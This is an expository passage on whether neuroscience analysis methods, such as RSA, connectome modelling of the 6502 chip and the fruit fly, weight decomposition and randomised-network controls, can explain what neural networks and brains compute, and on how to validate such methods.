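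Lampinen and colleagues agree that the analyses are worth doing. The easy features that dominate the scores do affect the behaviour of their networks, and the two networks that looked alike did share a calculation. A high score can reflect a real similarity in part of what two systems compute, but it can mislead researchers about how similar the systems are overall.

Correlations between neurons' responses may also contain information about what each neuron is tuned to. In *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, Lässig (2026) trained a decoder to estimate which angle of line each neuron preferred, using only the correlations among 512 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex and no information about what the mouse had seen. This method compares neurons across stimuli, whereas RSA compares stimuli across neurons. The average error was 25 degrees, compared with 41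 for the best fixed guess. When the decoder only had to classify neurons as closer to preferring horizontal or vertical, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. For diagonal lines, it was close to chance. The decoder had learned from labelled neurons in the same brain, so researchers still had to measure tuning in the usual way first. It worked because neurons that prefer one particular angle respond more alike than the others do. If every angle had been related to its neighbours in the same way, no decoder could have distinguished horizontal from vertical using the correlations alone.

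### Animals as the standard of comparison

Thobani and colleagues propose setting the score a model needs to count as brain-like by measuring how well one animal's responses predict another's. They look for the strictest set of formulas that still translates between animals as accurately as possible, and call it the inter-animal transform class. They then require a model to pass under the same formulas, in both directions.

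The strictest option would pair each neuron with one neuron in the other animal. Weighted sums are more flexible, and a whole neural network is more flexible still. To compare them, the team trained several copies of a model of the mouse visual cortex from different random weights and treated the copies as animals. Weighted sums predicted one copy's activations only moderately well from another's. The reason was the activation function. The units' total inputs, before that function, were almost linearly related between copies, but applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately spoiled the relation. So the team undid the function, fitted the weighted sums, and applied the function again:

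predicted activations = f( W · f⁻¹(x) )

where x is the list of activations in the first copy and W holds the fitted weights. This predicted much better than weighted sums alone, and a seven-layer network trained on a million examples did not do substantially better.

Good predictions are not enough, because a very flexible formula could also translate between layers that do different things. Thobani and colleagues therefore calculated

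separation = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between copies of the same layer and b is the average dissimilarity to other layers. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the separation is 0.67. The new method separated layers better than RSA did, and better than matching single units. Strict matching did badly because it made even the same layer in two copies look different.

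Results from real brains are more mixed. An approximate version of the method again predicted best for recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice. In human brain scans, plain weighted sums did at least as well, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the activation function's effect to be detectable.

Predicting in both directions mattered more than the exact formula. A model could contain every signal in a brain area, plus an equal number that the brain lacks. It would predict the brain perfectly and so get top marks on an ordinary test, but the brain could predict only half of the model. When Thobani and colleagues ran the test in both directions, models that had seemed equally good got different scores. The best were those whose units had been trained to lie near others with similar responses, as neurons in the visual cortex do. A signal may seem to be missing from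 the brain only because the electrodes missed the neurons that carry it, and Thobani and colleagues plan to study how large this effect is.

This makes a high score easier to interpret, because it means the model's responses to these stimuli could pass for another animal's. Confounded pictures are still a problem, since a formula fitted on one set of images may fail on images where shape and texture vary independently. The method also depends on the simulated animals being a fair substitute for real ones, and Thobani and colleagues say they do not know whether different random weights produce the kind of variation found between brains.

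### What RSA on a chip would require

Jonas and Kording did not run RSA on the 6502. To do so, a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a stimulus. Single additions would work much better than whole games, since three games give only three distances. A response pattern could be the state of every transistor in a region at a fixed point in the instruction, and the distance between two patterns could be the number of transistors whose states differ. The clock would not affect these distances, because it does the same thing during every addition.

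The second matrix could come from a hypothesis. If a region holds the result of the sum, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 should produce the same pattern there, and 2 + 5 and 2 + 6 should not. If it holds the first number, 2 + 5 and 2 + 6 should match instead. A researcher could probably locate the accumulator this way. To find the carries, a researcher would already have to suspect that the system uses them, as with the lesions, and choose a pair such as 3 + 5 and 0 + 8. Both equal 8, but in binary the first sum carries three times and the second never does. Any difference that remains after accounting for the inputs should therefore lie along the carry path.

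Comparing the 6502 with another processor would be harder. Different designs take different numbers of clock cycles to carry out the same instruction, so the researcher would first have to align the stages of the calculation. The standard that Thobani and colleagues propose would not help much either. Two working copies of the 6502 respond identically, so the strictest formula would match each transistor to the same transistor in the other copy, and every other design would fail the standard.

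The two chips might also store numbers differently. In ordinary binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so all eight digits differ. In Gray code, which some sensors use, neighbouring numbers always differ in only one digit.

| Pair of numbers | Digits that differ in binary | Digits that differ in Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 127 | 7 | 1 |
| 0 and 128 | 1 | 2 |
| 127 and 128 | 8 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.99. These three numbers make the contrast unusually sharp, but the two registers hold the same values, and the researcher would have to know both codes to see that they match.

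## Does a complete wiring diagram explain what a system computes?

Unlike RSA, which ignores how units are connected, a connectome records little else. An example with one unit shows why connections alone do not determine a computation. Suppose the unit has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and both connections have a weight of 1. The unit outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs is above its threshold.

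| A | B | Sum | Output with threshold 1.5 | Output with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 1.5 the unit computes "A and B", and with a threshold of 0.5 it computes "A or B". The wiring diagram, including the weights, is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know the threshold or see how the unit responds when only one input is 1.

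Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the 6502 chip, the fruit fly's nervous system and any artificial network whose weights they can access. They also know exactly how a transistor or an artificial unit turns its inputs into an output, but they do not know this for most of the fly's neurons.

### Sorting transistors by their connections

Anatomists often begin with a wiring diagram by sorting the neurons into types. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, describe a program that does this without labelled examples. It assumes that every unit belongs to one hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between two units depends only on their types and the distance d between them. For types m and n, one version of the formula is

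p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + exp((d − μ_mn) / λ_mn))

Here μ_mn is the distance at which the connection probability is halfway between its maximum and minimum, and λ_mn sets how gradually it falls. The background probability p_min allows for errors in the data. With p_max = 0.9, p_min = 0.01, μ = 50 and λ = 10, units 20 apart connect with a probability of 0.86, and units 80 apart with a probability of 0.05.

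The program searches for the grouping and the values of μ and λ that make the observed wiring most probable, and it also works out the number of types. Distance matters because two neurons of the same type at opposite ends of a tissue may have no partners in common. When Jonas and Kording left distance out, the program found too many types, most of them small neighbourhoods of connected cells.

They first tested the method on simulated wiring, and it recovered the true types well. It did poorly when the simulated cells varied continuously instead of falling into distinct types. They then applied it to 950 cells from a mouse retina, adding the depth of each cell and of its synapses. The groups it found largely matched the main classes that anatomists recognise, but were coarser than their full list of 71 types. In the worm *C. elegans*, the method mostly separated motor neurons, sensory neurons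 and the neurons between them, though it merged some known types.

On the 6502, Jonas and Kording chose the region containing the X, Y and S registers. One of the resulting groups consisted of clocked transistors, which hold data. Two were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A fourth connected the registers to a shared set of wires called a data bus, and a fifth controlled the arithmetic unit.

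These groups are real, and a chip designer would recognise them. They are roles rather than physical types, because the chip has only one type of switching transistor. On this chip, a transistor's connections largely define its role. For example, a transistor that connects an output wire to ground when its input is high works as an inverter. Two of the groups are both inverters, and they differ in whether the terminal labelled C1 or the one labelled C2 is grounded. That split may have no meaning, because the photographs of the chip did not show which of a transistor's two switched terminals was which.

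Jonas and Kording used the original schematics to identify the groups. Without the schematics, a researcher would have had five unlabeled sets of similarly connected transistors. The grouping also put the bus transistors of all three registers together, although programs use the registers differently. S keeps track of a list in memory where the processor stores temporary data, while X and Y often hold positions in a table.

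In their 2017 study, Jonas and Kording call the result superficially impressive but say it comes nowhere near an understanding of the processor. They knew of no algorithm for getting from anatomy to function that went much beyond sorting cells into types.

### Simulating the chip exactly

The netlist was far more useful for simulation. Together with the known behaviour of a transistor, it was enough to reproduce the chip exactly, and Jonas and Kording could not have done their 2017 study without it.

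A simulator answers questions one at a time. Take the part of the chip that adds two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry. It has 17 binary inputs, so there are

2¹⁷ = 131,072

possible sums. The simulator can produce the right answer to each of them, and someone could print all the answers without noticing that the circuit adds. The rule for one column of a sum takes two lines and covers every case. It also shows how to extend the circuit to 16 digits, which the printed table does not.

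In a small circuit, a researcher can work out from the wiring how the output voltage depends on the inputs, but the logical operation also depends on what the voltages represent. For example, two switching transistors in series between an output wire and ground form a NAND gate if a high voltage stands for 1. If a low voltage stands for 1, the same circuit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. Real chips often use both conventions on different wires. So even a researcher who knows all the connections and the exact behaviour of each transistor has to find out what the voltages represent from how the rest of the system uses them.

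A simulation makes it much easier to test the idea that a group of transistors is an adder, but researchers have to come up with that idea first.

### Predicting a fly's neurons from their connections

Electron microscopes can now map every synapse in a small brain, but not the properties of the neurons. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, list some of what is missing: how easily each neuron becomes active, how strong each synapse is, direct electrical links between cells, and the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. They regard a connectome as necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

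Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to fill in some of the missing properties by training. They built a model of the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage V follows an equation of the form

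τ · dV/dt = −V + V_rest + Σ wⱼ · f(Vⱼ)

where τ sets how quickly the neuron reacts, V_rest is its voltage at rest, and the sum covers the neurons that send it signals. The function f turns negative values into zero. The strength of each connection is

wⱼ = sign × scale × number of synapses

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) comes mainly from data on the neurons' neurotransmitters. Neurons of the same type share τ and V_rest, and connections between the same two types share a scaling factor. This leaves 734 unknown parameters, whereas a model without the connectome would have well over a million.

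The team found values for the unknowns by using gradient descent to train the model to estimate motion in video clips, without any recordings of neural activity. A small second network converted the model neurons' activity into an estimate of the motion. It received activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly model had to make the comparison over time that motion detection requires. The team trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with results from 26 published studies of real flies.

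Some of the fly's visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that neurons called T4 respond to moving bright edges, that neurons called T5 respond to moving dark edges, and that their main input neurons are not tuned to motion.

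Lappalainen and colleagues then removed information from the models to see what the predictions depended on.

| Information in the model | Brightening or darkening | Whether T4 and T5 are tuned to direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full connectome, trained | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full connectome, random values for the unknowns | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Signs and connections but not synapse counts, trained | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |

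The models got the first column of results right without any training, so that column is less impressive than it looks. They probably could because each inhibitory connection reverses a signal, so the signs along the main path from the eye are often enough to tell whether a neuron responds more to brightening or darkening. Direction is a harder test, and the models needed both the wiring and training on the task to get it right.

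The researchers chose to train the model to detect motion because many earlier experiments had shown that these neurons detect it. In Marr's terms, they supplied the computational level and much of the implementation, and training determined the rest. They would have had to guess the task for a brain area whose purpose nobody knows. The model left out electrical synapses and several other features of real neurons, and it wrongly predicted the response of Tm4, an important cell type.

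### One wiring diagram, two directions of motion

Although all 50 models had the same wiring and task, some neurons behaved differently from one model to another. The models fell into three groups according to how a neuron called T4c behaved.

| Response of T4c in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
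| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups differ in error by less than 0.4%, so the task barely favours the correct answer. The fly's wiring is ambiguous in the same way as that of the unit that computes either AND or OR.

The difference comes from two types of neuron, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4c from opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. Mi4's inhibition comes from the upper side of the area T4c sees and arrives with a delay. When a bright edge moves down, it reaches the upper side first, so the delayed inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation from the centre. When the edge moves up, the excitation comes first and T4c responds. In the models that preferred downward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 had swapped preferences, which put the effective inhibition on the lower side.

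Measuring T4c's preferred direction alone can settle this. If T4c prefers upward motion, only the first group of models remains, and those models also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

A neuron's immediate connections did not reliably indicate whether it detects motion. A neuron needs unevenly arranged input from several places in the image to compare them. Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that 19 cell types have such input, but the models predicted that only 12 of them are tuned to motion.

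### When a few recordings are enough

The missing properties matter most when signals can travel in loops. Suppose a unit feeds back to itself through a connection of weight 1, and keeps a fraction g of its activity at each step:

x(t + 1) = g · x(t)

The activity falls by half in about 7 steps if g is 0.9 and in about 69 steps if g is 0.99. A 10% increase in g, which no wiring diagram shows, therefore makes the unit's memory last about ten times as long.

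In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this uncertainty with pairs of simulated networks. In each pair, the "teacher" stands for the real brain. The "student" has the teacher's connections but not its values for properties such as each neuron's gain (how strongly it responds to a given input). The researchers adjusted these values until the student reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether the student's remaining neurons also matched. Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, one of a circuit that controls movement in larvae and one of a circuit that tracks the direction an adult fly is facing.

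According to *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, an account of the same theory, a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the number of recorded neurons required depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, rather than on its total number of neurons. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons can be enough to track all three. The theory also indicates which neurons would be the most informative. Without the connectome, the student network failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons.

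How well a wiring diagram predicts activity also depends on how dense the wiring is. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, treated each one as a brain, and trained a copy that had the same connections but unknown strengths. The activity of matching units had a median correlation of 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. Missing connections are informative because each one fixes a weight at zero. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly's visual system probably lies between the cases with and without these estimates, since synapse counts show the relative strength of some connections.

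These results are about predicting activity, which is different from explaining it. A student that perfectly matches its teacher is a second copy of the system, useful mainly because researchers can experiment on it freely.

### Reading a function from the fly's wiring

In a few cases, researchers have used a wiring diagram to form an explanation that experiments later supported. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from connections alone which part of the image certain neurons in the fly's visual system respond to. He also predicted that three types of Dm3 neuron and three types of TmY neuron help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the predicted function of Dm3.

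It probably helped that the fly's visual system consists of repeated columns, each corresponding to a point in the eye, so a neuron's connections show which points it combines. It probably also helped that neuroscientists have known what an orientation detector looks like since Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats. The connections of a neuron deep in the brain don't map onto the outside world in this way.

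Kyllmann and Keesey's review also describes two groups of visual neurons, LC10a and LC10c, which respond to objects about the size of another fly. Each group excites a neuron that inhibits the other group. The researchers who found this arrangement proposed that it works as a switch, with one group silencing the other. They also predicted from the wiring that a fly's aggressive state would affect the switch, and their experiments that triggered aggression with light supported this.

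The experiments were necessary, because mutual inhibition does not always make a switch. Let x and y be the activity of the two groups, each with a constant input of 1 and inhibited by the other with strength w:

dx/dt = −x + f(1 − w·y)

dy/dt = −y + f(1 − w·x)

where f again turns negative values into zero. If w is 0.5, both groups settle at 1/(1 + w), or about 0.67, and stay active together. If w is 2, that balance is unstable. A slight advantage for x grows until x reaches 1 and y falls to 0. The diagram has the same two inhibitory arrows in both cases.

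Conclusions about a whole brain can also depend on assumptions about its activity. Graph analyses of the fly connectome have found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily through the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a model of how activity spreads along the connections, and reports that the activity is best described by small, independent groups of neurons with little effect outside the group. Both can be true of the same wiring. If each connection passes on a tenth of a change, a path of three connections passes on a thousandth. The paper also discusses a program that sorted the neurons of part of the fly brain into clusters and recovered several well-studied circuits. It remains unclear under what kind of activity those clusters would carry out separate computations.

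Simulation can help researchers find explanations if they use it to search for the neurons behind a behavior. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a study in which researchers simulated the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart of the spinal cord. They started from a neuron that makes the fly walk when activated, and searched the neurons it influences for the source of the leg rhythm. They identified a circuit of three neurons, which is small enough to understand, unlike the full simulation. The simulation also predicted that a previously untested neuron, DNb08, would produce rhythmic leg movements. When the researchers activated DNb08 in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, but not as they do in walking.

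### Are the largest weights the important ones?

Researchers know every weight in an artificial network and can calculate each unit's output exactly. The network's own program is already a perfect simulation. In the AND and OR example, they could read the unit's function from its bias, which acts as the threshold.

This stops working as units are added. A unit that turns negative totals into zero is either off or passes its total on unchanged. Once a researcher knows which units are on, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs. But 100 units can be on or off in up to

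2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

combinations, each with its own weighted sum. The weights imply all of these formulas, and no one could learn anything by listing them.

One way to simplify a wiring diagram is to look only at the strongest connections. Engineers often shrink neural networks this way, deleting the smallest weights on the assumption that they matter least. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on three image classifiers, the small LeNet-5 and the deeper ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their results concern connections rather than units.

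Chen and colleagues ranked the weights by size and also by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the top tenths of the two rankings shared slightly more than 25% of their weights. The overlap would be 100% if the rankings were identical and about 10% if they were unrelated, so size is a weak guide to importance. The true overlap may be higher, because removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy by hardly more than the noise, and noise in the ranking pushes the overlap towards 10%. They consider this part of the study most reliable for LeNet-5.

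They also changed groups of weights together. In ResNet-18, adding a small fixed amount to the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.18 points, compared with 6.33 for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights gave an even larger difference, but that test is biased towards large weights because it changes them more. For example, a 50% increase adds 0.4 to a weight of 0.8 but only 0.005 to a weight of 0.01.

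Some of the listed accuracy drops cannot be percentage points, although Chen and colleagues describe them that way. On a harder set of images, one drop is 72.36, but the networks seem to have started at an accuracy of only about 40%. If the figures are relative losses, the comparison between large and random weights still holds.

In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest. The networks could largely make up for the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without that tenth, both ResNets fell to about chance on CIFAR-10 and stayed there. When the team divided this tenth further, the lasting damage came mainly from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the ResNets nearly recovered from losing the other bands. Removing the whole tenth may simply leave a network with too little capacity, but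 that explanation is less convincing for a band that small. The team gives no estimates of how much the results vary between runs.

The size of a weight should be an unreliable guide to its importance. A connection contributes its weight multiplied by the activation that arrives, so a weight of 5 from a unit that is always silent contributes nothing. Size can also change without any change in function, as in the earlier example of tripling a unit's activation. The number of synapses between two neurons has a similar weakness as a measure of importance because, as Kyllmann and Keesey note, it does not translate directly into the strength of the connection.

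### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

A computation usually depends on many weights at once, so some researchers look for groups of weights that work together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list θ and try to write it as a sum of simpler lists:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a component, which ideally corresponds to one mechanism, and the network should need only a few components for any given input. This method divides up the weights, much as a sparse autoencoder divides up the activations those weights produce.

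There are many ways to write the same weights as a sum. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs:

first output = 2x₁ + x₂

second output = x₁ + 2x₂

One way to split the weights is by input. The first component adds 2x₁ to the first output and x₁ to the second, and the other component adds x₂ to the first output and 2x₂ to the second. Alternatively, one component could add 1.5(x₁ + x₂) to both outputs, while the other adds 0.5(x₁ − x₂) to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both ways give the same totals.

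Which way is simpler depends on the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are never active together, the first way needs only one component at a time and the second needs both. If x₁ and x₂ are always either equal or opposite, the first way needs both components and the second needs only one at a time. So to explain a network from its weights, a researcher also has to know what inputs it receives.

Size is the main practical difficulty. Every component is as long as the full list of weights, so storing 1,000 of them would take 1,000 times as much memory as the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) avoids this by splitting each layer's table of weights W into much smaller pieces:

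W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the pattern v is present in the layer's input and adds that amount of the pattern u to the layer's output. A table with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, while one piece needs 1,536 numbers. Researchers can add related pieces together to form full components, which may span several layers.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, also splits a table into such pieces, but it uses only the numbers in the table. For the layer with two inputs, the pieces would always be the sum and the difference. VPD, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, allows more pieces and groups weights by their effects on the rest of the network, taking later nonlinear functions into account.

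The approach has quickly scaled to larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the main earlier method needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Their method worked on models only slightly larger and more complex than the earlier method could handle. A year later, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied VPD to the weights of a language model. The best evidence that the components are real mechanisms still comes from toy models, where Bushnaq and colleagues knew the correct mechanisms and their method recovered them better than the earlier one did.

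## How can a borrowed method be checked before its results are believed?

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their results on toy models with known mechanisms. A researcher who applies a method like VPD to a large model cannot do this, because the model's mechanisms are not known, and has to test the method in other ways.

### Checking the assumptions

Every method takes something about the data for granted. Lindsay proposes finding out first whether the system violates any of these assumptions. One of her examples is noise correlation, which measures whether two neurons depart from their average responses together when an animal sees the same stimulus repeatedly:

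noise correlation = average of (a − ā)(b − b̄) / (s_a · s_b)

Here a and b are the two neurons' responses to one presentation, ā and b̄ are their averages, and s_a and s_b are their standard deviations. Most artificial networks respond identically every time, so the formula gives 0/0.

When a researcher adds noise to a network, the correlation between units depends on where the noise enters. If two units receive the same input, each with a weight of 1, noise added to that input gives a correlation of 1. Noise added to each unit separately gives 0, and equal amounts of both kinds give 0.5. Rhythms raise a similar problem in feedforward networks.

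Researchers can build some missing features into a network less arbitrarily. For example, they can train networks in which each unit either only excites or only inhibits others, as neuroscientists generally assume real neurons do. Lindsay accepts such networks as test systems if the researcher adds the feature thoughtfully.

Granger causality analysis indicated a false link between the two parts of the 6502's decoder. The method is a guide to causes only if the recordings include every signal that affects more than one region. Checking this assumption could also have given researchers reason to doubt the link.

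Some of a method's assumptions come to light only after it has failed on an artificial network. Its defenders might say that it works on brains because brains evolved and learn by local rules, in which each connection changes according to signals available at that connection. Gradient descent, which trains artificial networks, instead relies on the error of the whole network. Lindsay treats this defense as testable, since researchers can train networks with local rules and see whether the method works better on them.

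### Planting a known answer

A researcher can also write an algorithm into a network and see whether the method finds it. In 2023 David Lindner and co-workers released Tracr, a program that translates short, human-written programs into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes, at each position in a row of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the letters a, x, x, b, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. In the translated network, a feed-forward block marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. A good method should identify only this block and this head.

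Networks made this way look unnatural, because most of their weights are zero and each quantity has its own direction. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and co-workers, instead contains networks trained to implement a chosen program. During training, the team copied one part's activation from one run into another and penalised the network if its output did not change as the program's output would. A second penalty discouraged the remaining parts from affecting the output.

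Scoring a method on a network with a planted algorithm requires both the share of the algorithm that the method finds and the share of its report that is wrong. Suppose the algorithm uses 10 of the network's 1,000 connections, and a method reports 16, of which 8 are correct. It has found 80% of the algorithm, but half of its report is wrong. A method that reported all 1,000 connections would find 100% of the algorithm, but 99% of its report would be wrong. The score that Wang and Kording used on the 6502 also takes false reports into account.

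The same idea works for comparisons between networks and brains. *System identification of neural systems* examines whether a network that reproduces brain recordings well must have the right architecture. The study replaced the brain with a known artificial network and checked whether the usual comparisons, including CKA, could identify that network's architecture. Success varied a good deal and depended on the choice of images as well as on the architecture.

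Success on a small planted network may not carry over to a large trained one. A planted program has a few clean steps, while a trained language model has backup parts, signals spread over many units, and later layers that compensate for damage. Hand-made tests may also favour methods that find simple mechanisms, as Lindsay warns. A success therefore shows only that a method can work under easy conditions. But if the network meets the method's assumptions and the method still misses a two-step program, there is little reason to expect better results on a harder system. Testers could make planted networks more like trained ones by adding some of these difficulties, such as a second copy of the attention head, and noting when the method starts to fail.

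### Looking where there is nothing to find

In 2009 Craig Bennett and co-workers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, standard analyses of the time still found voxels in the fish that appeared to respond to the task. These analyses tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 voxels and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, about ten voxels will pass by chance. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 10 million for each voxel keeps the chance of any false result below 0.1%.

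The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. The researchers gave the model random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several patterns passed the usual 5% threshold, though the network had learned nothing. They expect that correcting for multiple tests would remove these. But a probe, or probing classifier, also did better than guessing, which is harder to dismiss.

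The probe succeeded because random weights scramble information without necessarily destroying it. Suppose two units mix two input signals A and B at random:

u₁ = 0.3A + 0.8B

u₂ = 0.9A − 0.2B

A probe can still recover A exactly, because

A = (0.2u₁ + 0.8u₂) / 0.78

If the words of a review contain clues to its tone, a probe can find them in a random network too. To learn what training has added, a researcher therefore has to compare the trained network with randomised ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole method on B randomised copies and calculating

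p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. This test was tried on three probing tasks, with 100 copies for each.

| What the probe had to predict | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Much better in every layer | Not reliably better in any layer |
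| The part of speech of each word (BERT) | Better | Reliably better only in the middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160M) | Much better | Reliably better in the final layers |

The comparison shows only how much information about parts of speech BERT's trained layers add in a form that a simple probe can read. Most of the layers may still contain such information, since much of it is already in the words themselves. For example, "the" is an article wherever it appears.

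For the place names, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token, and only the layers after them were randomised. The probe could explain about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after they had passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers, the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. That ratio is so large because those scores varied little, so it is evidence that the gain was real but not a measure of its size.

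Complete randomisation is only one of several possible controls, and each suits a different question.

| Control | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the architecture alone produce the result? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Was the information already in the input? |
| Shuffled labels | Would the method find a pattern for any set of labels? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Does the result depend on individual units? |
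| A partly trained network | When in training does the result appear? |

Most of these controls require no retraining, and some need only a single extra run. Neuroscientists, who can't give a brain random connections, can instead shuffle their data or compare a finding with simulated data that contain only what they already know. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that many researchers skip this kind of comparison and so present existing knowledge as a discovery. He estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies.

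Other methods besides probes can also produce seemingly meaningful results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, still looked plausible after researchers randomised the weights. In other studies, sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers. Dipani and Ratan Murty's localizer did better, clearly separating their trained vision networks from the untrained ones.

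An interpretation can be wrong even if the result passes such a control. A chip with the same transistors but random wiring would not run Space Invaders, so it would probably have no transistors tuned to the brightness of the picture and none that stop only Donkey Kong when disabled. Both findings on the 6502 were misleading, but they would have passed the control because they reflect real structure in the chip.

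### Asking whether the answer is unique

A method may also find a correct explanation and miss others that fit the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is set to zero. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A alone and B alone, which are interchangeable, and excludes the two together, which is the only complete description.

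More experiments can distinguish between these explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. If only B mattered, it would output 0. Similarly, setting B to 1 rules out the explanation based on A alone. Such experiments can shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly but cannot lengthen it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a trained network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The team tried both usual ways of explaining a network.

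One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then work out what its units do. The team deleted every possible combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as "A or B", by dividing its activations into a range that stands for 0 and a range that stands for 1. An interpretation counted as valid if the gates agreed with each other from layer to layer. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

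The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is not. To test whether certain units hold the value of "A or B", a researcher runs both the algorithm and the network on the inputs (0, 0), where "A or B" is 0. The researcher then replaces that value with the one from another run, on (1, 1), where it is 1. The algorithm now outputs 1. If the chosen units really hold "A or B", copying their activations from the second run into the first should make the network output 1 too. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is

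IIA = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tried

The team tested only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other had a perfect score, with each algorithm scoring perfectly in at least one place.

Larger networks had even more explanations. The table gives medians for networks trained on single logic gates, excluding networks for which the search found nothing.

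| Units in each hidden layer | Explanations found by starting from circuits | Explanations found by starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation of the first kind, and fewer than 2% had exactly one of the second. The circuit figures are underestimates because the team had to skip the largest circuits.

The totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. The network has only six hidden units, so the 85 circuits for XOR must share many parts, and two of them can differ by a single connection. Méloux and colleagues count the circuits as incompatible because they place the algorithm in different parts of the network. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms both got perfect scores, since a researcher who had tried only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

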